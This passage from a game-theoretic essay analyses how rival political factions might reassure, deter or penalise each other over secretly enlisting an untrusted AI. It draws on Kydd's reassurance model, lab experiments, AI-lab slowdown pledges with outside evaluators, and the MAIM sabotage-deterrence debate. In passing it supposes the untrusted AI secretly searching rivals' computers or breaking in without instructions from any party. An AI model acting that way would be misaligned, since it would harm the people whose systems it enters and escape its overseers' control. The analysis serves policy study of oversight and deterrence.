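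Kydd's theory also assumes more initial distrust than the Reds have. The Reds begin with only a one-in-ten suspicion that the Blues are committed enlisters, and in Kydd's model, benign sides with 90% trust should cooperate without any first step. The model leaves out the uneasy middle group whose fears reinforce each other in the conflict game. Kydd's remedy becomes relevant to the Reds once enough alarms have convinced them that the Blues are probably hostile.

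### Too hot or too cold

Scholars known as offensive realists think that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and have to assume the worst. They doubt that useful signals exist in practice, an objection that Yoder and Haynes call a "Goldilocks problem". When states are frightened, a gesture big enough to be convincing is too dangerous even for peaceful ones. When they feel safe, the gesture carries so little risk that a hostile state can fake it while waiting for a better opportunity. In Kydd's model, however, a step of the right size always exists. Yoder and Haynes tested in the laboratory whether people can find and recognise it.

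They recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University. The computer paired participants at random and assigned each one a type, benign or hostile, with money in place of the payoffs above. Participants knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, each participant saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a small reward, and played the second round. Each session repeated this between 24 and 43 times, which produced 8,046 observations.

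The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth least, and nearly 85% when it was worth most. Cooperating at low stakes was therefore weak evidence that a player was benign, and participants' trust rose more after cooperation at higher stakes. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

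But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that every benign pair will end up cooperating. Across all trust levels, only just over 40% of benign pairs did so, even at the most effective first-round stakes. With trust at two-thirds, the highest rate was 54%. With trust at one-third, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes, which casts doubt on Kydd's claim that low trust need not prevent reassurance.

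These results come from fairly favourable conditions. Yoder and Haynes first ran trials with trust at one-third only, found far less cooperation than the theory predicted, and added higher levels to see the full pattern. An experiment at 10% trust would presumably have produced even less cooperation.

Many players were too pessimistic. Benign players refused to cooperate in 43% of the first rounds in which cooperating was the better choice given how other participants actually behaved. For example, when trust was two-thirds and the first round was worth 0.6 of the second, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and refusing earned 65. Where conditions favoured cooperating, players who refused also learned less from a cooperative partner. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 among those who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time,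 compared with 79%.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a habit of mind that only some people have, not the rational response to uncertainty that offensive realists believe it to be. Experienced politicians might be less prone to it than undergraduates, or might have picked it up through their work. If the Blues were planning a gesture of restraint, it would matter a great deal who was running the Red committee at the time.

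### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985. As an early gesture, he stopped testing nuclear weapons that August. American officials dismissed this as propaganda because the Soviets had just finished a busy run of tests and could pause without losing much. A hostile leader could easily have done the same.

His later steps were harder to fake. In December 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States and let American inspectors watch. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. Soviet troops finished leaving Afghanistan in February 1989. When the communist governments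 of eastern Europe collapsed later that year, he let them go, which is the concession a leader who wanted to dominate Europe would have been least willing to make.

The case fits the theory well, but a weak Soviet economy could explain some of the same behaviour. A hostile government that was running out of money might also have cut its army and left Afghanistan, so these steps were weaker evidence of good intentions than they would have been from a rich country. Abandoning eastern Europe is harder to explain as a way to save money. Gorbachev had been in office for nearly four years by January 1989, but Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new American president, George H. W. Bush, said that month that the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western allies.

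Offensive realists can also point out that the Soviet Union ceased to exist three years after the speech to the United Nations. Its internal troubles probably contributed more to this than its concessions abroad, but a cautious Red leader might still find the example discouraging.

### Rival AI companies call for restraint

A more recent attempt at reassurance concerns building AI rather than enlisting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI labs, which rarely agree on anything, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September.

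Connor Martin, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, said the companies seem to see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A stag hunt seems a better description, because a company that would slow down once reassured is a conditional faction. Reassurance could work if the leaders meant what they wrote.

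It is hard to judge from a company's words whether it sincerely wants a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. A general slowdown would suit a company in the lead whether or not it was worried about safety. Karpf therefore objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

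The statements did carry some cost. AI shares fell that week while both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders can reveal peaceful intentions by announcing them, if the resulting market adjustment is costly enough. But all four companies spoke up in September, so either all of them were sincere or the cost was too small to keep the insincere ones quiet.

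Anthropic also took one step alone by promising outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared this to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company that planned to cheat would have more to fear from these evaluators than an honest one, so the promise is better evidence of honesty than the essay. But it did not require Anthropic to slow down before its competitors did. The plan left limits on pace to later stages, which need agreement across the industry and then between governments. In Kydd's terms, the step may have been too small to rule out a company that wanted to look good now and race later.

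Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that by November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and a White House accord had recommended similar arrangements across the industry. He also announced further voluntary measures and proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, though he still rejected a pause. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists OpenAI as also wanting to pace development. The promise will be harder to keep when it means releasing a model later than a competitor does.

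### What the Reds could give up in six weeks

The Reds could copy Anthropic and let the Blues send two observers to work at Red headquarters, with access to meetings and computers. An honest party would lose some privacy, but a party that was using the AI would also risk exposure. However, an adviser could still run the whole operation from home while the observers watched the office.

A party could also reassure its rival by giving up things that only a party with the AI could do well. The Reds might promise to send every voter the same printed leaflet instead of a million personal letters, and to wait a full day before answering any attack. A party that relies on human staff would lose fairly little, because it couldn't write a million letters anyway, while a party that had enlisted the AI would give up much of the help it had taken such a risk to get. The Blues could check the promise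 from outside by collecting leaflets and timing the replies. They still couldn't rule out that the AI was secretly searching their computers, so the restraint would reassure them about only some uses of the AI.

The Reds should avoid gestures that make them easier to attack, such as handing over passwords or deleting backups. Such gestures would be a sacrifice, but they would increase the Reds' losses if the Blues turned out to be hostile, and would tempt undecided Blues to attack. No one has tried any of these proposals on factions suspected of enlisting an AI.

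The six-week campaign is short, but perhaps long enough for one step of reassurance, whereas Gorbachev took several over four years. Suppose each day matters equally, and the parties agree to abstain under observation for a trial period before deciding about the rest. Under Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, the trial should last between 12 and 17 days if trust is 20%, and at least 7 days but less than 9 if trust is 10%. In a real campaign the last week probably matters most, so the trial would have to be longer to put enough at stake.

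The calculation also assumes that both parties can see how the trial went. Suppose the Reds never mistake abstention for enlistment but sometimes miss a Blue party secretly using the AI. If they miss a share m of such parties, a trial that looks clean raises their trust from t to t / (t + (1 − t)m). Their trust reaches the necessary one-half only if m is no more than t / (1 − t). With trust at 20%, the Reds would have to catch at least three out of four secret users within the trial period, and with trust at 10%, at least eight out of nine. Two observers in the front office would probably catch fewer.

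## Threats, penalties and safer alternatives

Reassurance can't change the mind of a committed enlister. Suppose the Blues are one, with a cost of 0.5 in the running example. If they see a 33% chance that the Reds will enlist the AI too, they expect to gain about 0.17 by enlisting it. If the Reds convince the Blues that the Reds will abstain, the Blues' expected gain rises to 0.5, so they still enlist, and the Reds lose 8.

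The deterrence model's strongest case is that a policy making committed enlisters abstain would also calm the 23% of factions that enlist only out of fear.

The Reds could threaten to enlist the AI if their rivals do. They could also support a penalty for enlisting, such as a fine or a ban from office, or look for a trustworthy substitute, perhaps a weaker AI that outside experts have examined, so that a party that abstains still has some help. The calculations comparing these options are new and use the conflict game of Baliga and Sjöström. Nobody has measured the quantities for real factions.

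### Threatening to enlist in reply

If a Blue party commits to enlisting the AI and the Reds quickly match it, Blue loses the gain of 1 and still bears its own cost. When the Reds would otherwise abstain, a Blue party with a cost of 0.5 will hold back if it sees more than a 50% chance that they will find out and reply in time. With a cost of 0.1, it will hold back only if that chance is above 90%. The threat works worst on leaders who think the AI is harmless, because a reply would take away their advantage but leave them little worse off than before.

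The Blues also have to believe the threat. A Red party that loses less than 8 by enlisting the AI would rather enlist it in reply than be the only side without it, but the 20% of parties that are committed abstainers would not. If enlistment by both parties brought an extra loss of 9, as in the version of the game that resembles chicken, no Red party would want to reply, so the threat is least believable when joint enlistment is most dangerous.

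A conditional Blue party doesn't need to be threatened, because it would abstain if it trusted the Reds. If it hears that the Reds have an account ready and staff trained to use it, it may decide that they are about to start. And if the Reds ever carry out the threat, both parties will be using the AI.

### A penalty for enlisting

A penalty can make enlisting unattractive without bringing in a second AI. If every faction that enlists pays a certain penalty k, the share that enlists is

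(g − k) / (C − d + g).

With g at 1, d at 8 and C at 10, a penalty of 0.5 cuts enlistment from 33% to 17%. If each faction's suspicion of its rival stayed the same, the penalty would deter only 5% of factions. The rest of the reduction occurs because factions have less reason to fear that their rivals will enlist. A penalty of 1 would end enlistment in this example, because it would leave no committed enlisters for other factions to fear.

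In practice, penalties miss some parties that enlist the AI and fall on some that don't. Deterrence depends on how much larger a party's expected penalty is if it enlists the AI than if it abstains. A penalty of 2 that falls on 40% of enlisters and 15% of abstainers deters as much as a penalty of 0.5 that falls on every enlister and no abstainers. A penalty that fell on 30% of both groups would not deter anyone.

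It also matters who controls the penalty. Suppose the governing party appoints the prosecutors. The Blues might then fear that if the Reds won with the AI's help, they would use the new law to jail Blue leaders who had never used the AI. That would make abstaining alone worse, so d would rise. The penalty's benefit disappears once d reaches 9.5. At a d of 10, half of all factions enlist the AI, more than with no penalty.

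Governments face a similar choice of penalties when they try to protect AI systems from foreign attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American posture a significant gap. It proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. Officials would keep most of the detailed plan secret and publish a short, less specific statement. A vague warning may be enough to deter a rival acting out of ambition, but a rival acting out of fear also needs to know what it can safely do.

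### A trustworthy substitute

A good substitute makes it less harmful to be the only side without the untrusted AI. If it lowers d from 8 to 4, enlistment falls to 14%, the same as when both parties prepare their campaigns to survive without computers. A substitute might also help a party keep up well enough to halve its rival's gain from enlisting alone, in which case enlistment would fall to about 8%.

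The next table shows why a penalty and a substitute work well together.

| Policy | Committed enlisters | Others who enlist out of fear | Both parties abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 23% | 44% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 5% | 12% | 69% |
| Substitute that lowers d to 4 | 10% | 4% | 73% |
| Both | 5% | 2% | 86% |
| Penalty of 0.5 that raises d to 10 | 5% | 45% | 25% |

The substitute removes most of the enlistment that comes from fear, but if it leaves g at 1, committed enlisters still enlist the AI. The penalty reduces the number of both frightened and committed enlisters, but it is safe only if it doesn't frighten anyone. The Reds can adopt a substitute without knowing whether the Blues are ambitious or afraid, and without catching anyone enlisting the AI.

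Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply a related idea to states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Inspired by changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, they recommend making a country's AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Another analysis from RAND, an American research organisation, argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country or company that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead afterwards. This offers some reassurance to a party that can wait for the next election, but much less to one that expects to be on trial by then.

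A substitute can also create a new dependence. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, several governments turned down a safer American model for this reason. The Blues would likewise be right to hesitate to adopt a system the Reds had chosen and paid for.

### Threats when the evidence is uncertain

Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse deterrence as a game in which one side would like to attack and the other wants to retaliate only if an attack really happened. Their model fits a case where the Blues are committed enlisters and the Reds are conditional ones. Suppose both sides know that the Blues' cost is 0.5 and the Reds' is 4. An alarm always sounds if the Blues enlist the AI, and sometimes sounds even if they don't.

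With no false alarms, the Blues abstain, because they know the Reds would match them. With false alarms, neither side can follow a fixed rule. If the Blues never enlisted, the Reds would dismiss every alarm, and the Blues could then enlist safely. If the Blues always enlisted, the Reds would always reply, and the Blues would do better to abstain. So the Blues enlist just often enough that the Reds do equally well by replying to an alarm or ignoring it, and the Reds reply just often enough that the Blues do equally well by enlisting or abstaining.

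| False-alarm rate | Chance that the Blues enlist | Chance that the Reds reply to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 54% |
| 3% | 2.2% | 66% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 83% |
| 7% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove the general result that more misperception brings both more attacks and more retaliation. In this example, deterrence fails completely once the false-alarm rate passes 6.25%, because abstaining then exposes the Blues to so much mistaken retaliation that they do better by enlisting the AI. The alarm in the earlier example, which sounds for one innocent rival in five, is far too unreliable to support this kind of threat.

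Heavier punishment may help less than expected. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe an argument by the political scientist George Tsebelis that larger fines can leave crime unchanged because the police respond by making less effort. They call this an extreme case and expect that in a more realistic model, both crime and police effort would fall. The earlier calculation applied the penalty of 0.5 automatically. If election officials had to decide whether to open each investigation, a heavier fine might lead them to open fewer, which would offset some of its effect.

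More precise evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the Reds used to reply to a single kind of alarm, but new software sorts alarms into "certain" and "probable". The Reds may stop replying to the probable ones, which makes enlisting safer for a Blue party that expects to leave only faint traces. Enlistment then rises until the Reds find it worth replying to probable alarms again.

When there are several suspects, the Reds also have to work out whom to blame. In a model by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise, a more aggressive suspect makes the others bolder. If the Greens become notorious for using the AI, the Reds will tend to blame them for the next break-in, so the Blues face less suspicion and have more reason to attempt a break-in themselves. The same model implies that missing an attack can do less harm than blaming the wrong party. A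 missed attack encourages only the attacker, but if the Reds know that they often confuse two suspects, they hesitate to punish either. An untrusted AI is also a suspect, since it might have broken in without instructions from any party.

The Blues could also expand their use of the AI in small steps, starting with spelling, then speeches, then choosing which voters to visit, and finally searching Red computers. Schelling called this "salami tactics", and his remedy was a tripwire, a clear line that triggers a response when crossed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report conditions under which a tripwire works when the evidence is noisy. Crossing the line has to make strong evidence much more likely, both sides have to see that evidence, and both have to care enough about the future. If only the Reds see it, they will be tempted to dismiss a violation as bad luck, and the Blues will learn that crossing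 the line has no consequences. A six-week campaign gives both sides very little future to care about, but a line such as "no computer-written letters to voters" would at least leave evidence that everyone could read.

### When openness invites an attack

Secrecy causes much of the trouble, but inspections meant to reduce it can backfire. Baliga and Sjöström show that this can happen when a faction doesn't know whether its rival is fearful or greedy.

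In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small country has a weapons programme that may or may not succeed, and a larger country decides whether to attack it. A fearful attacker strikes if it thinks the small country is probably armed, to remove the danger, while a greedy one strikes if it thinks the small country is probably unarmed, because the attack will be easy. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and did not reveal the truth in either period.

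The Reds or the Blues could attack by breaking into the other party's computers. Suppose fearful Reds would attack if they thought there was more than a 60% chance that the Blues had the AI, and greedy Reds would attack if they thought the chance was less than 30%. If the Blues keep the Reds' estimate at 40%, neither kind attacks.

Now suppose inspectors truthfully report whether the Blues have the AI. Fearful Reds attack if the Blues have it, and greedy Reds attack if they don't. If the Blues think the Reds are equally likely to be fearful or greedy, they expect a 50% chance of attack either way. If they think the Reds are 70% likely to be greedy, inspections give them a reason to enlist the AI, because having it would cut the risk of attack from 70% to 30%.

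This result depends on real doubt about the rival's motives. If everyone knew that the Reds were only frightened, Blues who had abstained would gladly let inspectors in, so a refusal would reveal that the Blues had not abstained. Ambiguity also can't prevent every attack if fearful Reds would attack at a lower level of suspicion than is needed to deter greedy Reds.

Keeping the Reds unsure whether the Blues have enlisted an untrusted AI is a poor policy. In the model, the Reds are unsure because the weapons programme might have succeeded. With an AI, the Blues could keep the Reds' estimate at 40% only if parties in their position did enlist it about 40% of the time. The Blues would do better to prove that they have abstained and to have strong defences that don't rely on the AI. Reds motivated by fear would then have no threat to remove, and Reds motivated by greed would have no easy target.

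### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal to deter a dangerous use of AI, in this case by states that try to build superintelligence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the others through AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could still destroy them. MAIM instead relies on sabotaging a project before it succeeds.

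The proposal mainly aims to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. States would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. The proposal also asks states to communicate what would provoke sabotage and to build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

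Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI lacks what made nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual, so a rival may not know when to object. A threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe, because China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

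In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never halted it. He also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

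Poor information could lead to unnecessary attacks. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistaking this for a sprint to superintelligence. He warns that doubts about the other's intentions could push each side to attack first, like Schelling's armed homeowner and burglar, who may each shoot for fear that the other will.

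Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses roughly as much by halting its programme as it would if a rival destroyed the programme, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Nuclear powers can wait because they could still retaliate after an attack. Waiting is riskier in the AGI race modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The loser can't retaliate if the winner controls its AI, and both suffer a catastrophe if the winner can't control it.

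Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their plan. They say sabotage can deter a project even if its victim never learns who did it. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold, since the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no cyberattack has taken down its power grid. Even if a rival pressed on, they reply, the threat would force it to spend resources on protection and would reveal its intentions.

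The reply about exact lines is persuasive for attacks everybody would notice, such as a national blackout. It is weaker for AI research, where a state could cross a vague line without realising it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited sabotage could show the state that it had gone too far. But under the spiral model, a frightened state would read the sabotage as proof of hostility.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence than most of the critics, though they prefer cooperation. They think deterrence might slow dangerous projects for a while and leave more time for safety research. It probably can't stop them permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If projects also become hard to sabotage quietly, only missile strikes will remain, and a government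 could target the wrong building. The two also worry that rivals in such a standoff would want AI systems that are good at gaining power over an opponent, which could make those systems more dangerous to everyone. They conclude that it is unclear whether deterrence would raise or lower the total risk.

MAIM seems poorly suited to deterring a faction that secretly enlists an existing AI. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that advanced AI development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily. The Blues would need only an account and a few hours. If the Reds sabotaged that account, the Blues could open another the next day, whereas a state would need months or years to replace a ruined data centre.

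The Reds would also have to break into Blue computers to carry out the sabotage, which is what the Blues fear. The Reds might need the AI's help to do it. If they were wrong about the Blues, they would have attacked an innocent party six weeks before an election.

Abecassis's suggested repair applies better to the Reds and the Blues. He would draw the line earlier, at something rivals can monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. For the two parties, the equivalent might be access to the AI. The company that runs it could refuse to serve any campaign and let outside auditors look for violations. This would work only if neither party could run its own copy and both trusted the company more than they trusted each other.

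### Firm on the AI, reassuring on everything else

If the Reds can't tell whether the Blues are ambitious or afraid, they need a policy that helps in either case. They could support a penalty for any party that enlists the AI, including themselves, while giving the Blues as little reason as possible to fear losing the election. For example, they could promise not to prosecute Blue leaders over old quarrels, to leave the Blues' public funding alone, and to give them equal access to a substitute for the AI that both parties have tested.

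Like the substitute, these promises lower d, which includes both the help that a party goes without and what the winner might do afterwards. If the promises and the substitute together lower d to 4, a penalty of 0.5 becomes much safer. Even if the penalty then frightens people enough to raise d by 2, only 10% of factions enlist, compared with 50% when the same rise takes d from 8 to 10.

Several proposals for states also combine firmness with reassurance. Abecassis wants threats to come with credible assurances and a share of AI's benefits. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with a large lead in AI could make its rivals less tempted to attack first. The country could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty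 into the rules that govern its AI systems and limit who may use them for war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour enforceable agreements in which breaking the safety rules leaves a developer worse off than following them, so that cautious developers are no longer at a disadvantage.

A combined policy can fail if the Blues expect to suffer whether or not they enlist the AI. The Reds would need to let a court or an election authority that the Blues trust impose the penalty, and require strong evidence before anyone is punished. They would also have to keep their other promises while an accusation was being investigated. If the Reds withdrew those promises after the first rumour, the Blues would learn that abstaining offered no protection.

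The Reds shouldn't let the Blues keep using the AI, even for supposedly minor tasks that nobody can check. They also shouldn't rely on the substitute before it is ready, because a party that discovers in the last week that its safe system doesn't work may panic and turn to the untrusted one.

The penalty also has to match what the Blues hope to gain. In the running example, a penalty of 1 is enough to deter every committed enlister, because no party gains more than 1 by enlisting alone. Blue leaders who expected to go to prison if they lost might gain far more than that, and a fine would hardly matter to them. A believable promise of fair treatment could reduce that gain, so the fine would deter some Blues it otherwise would not.
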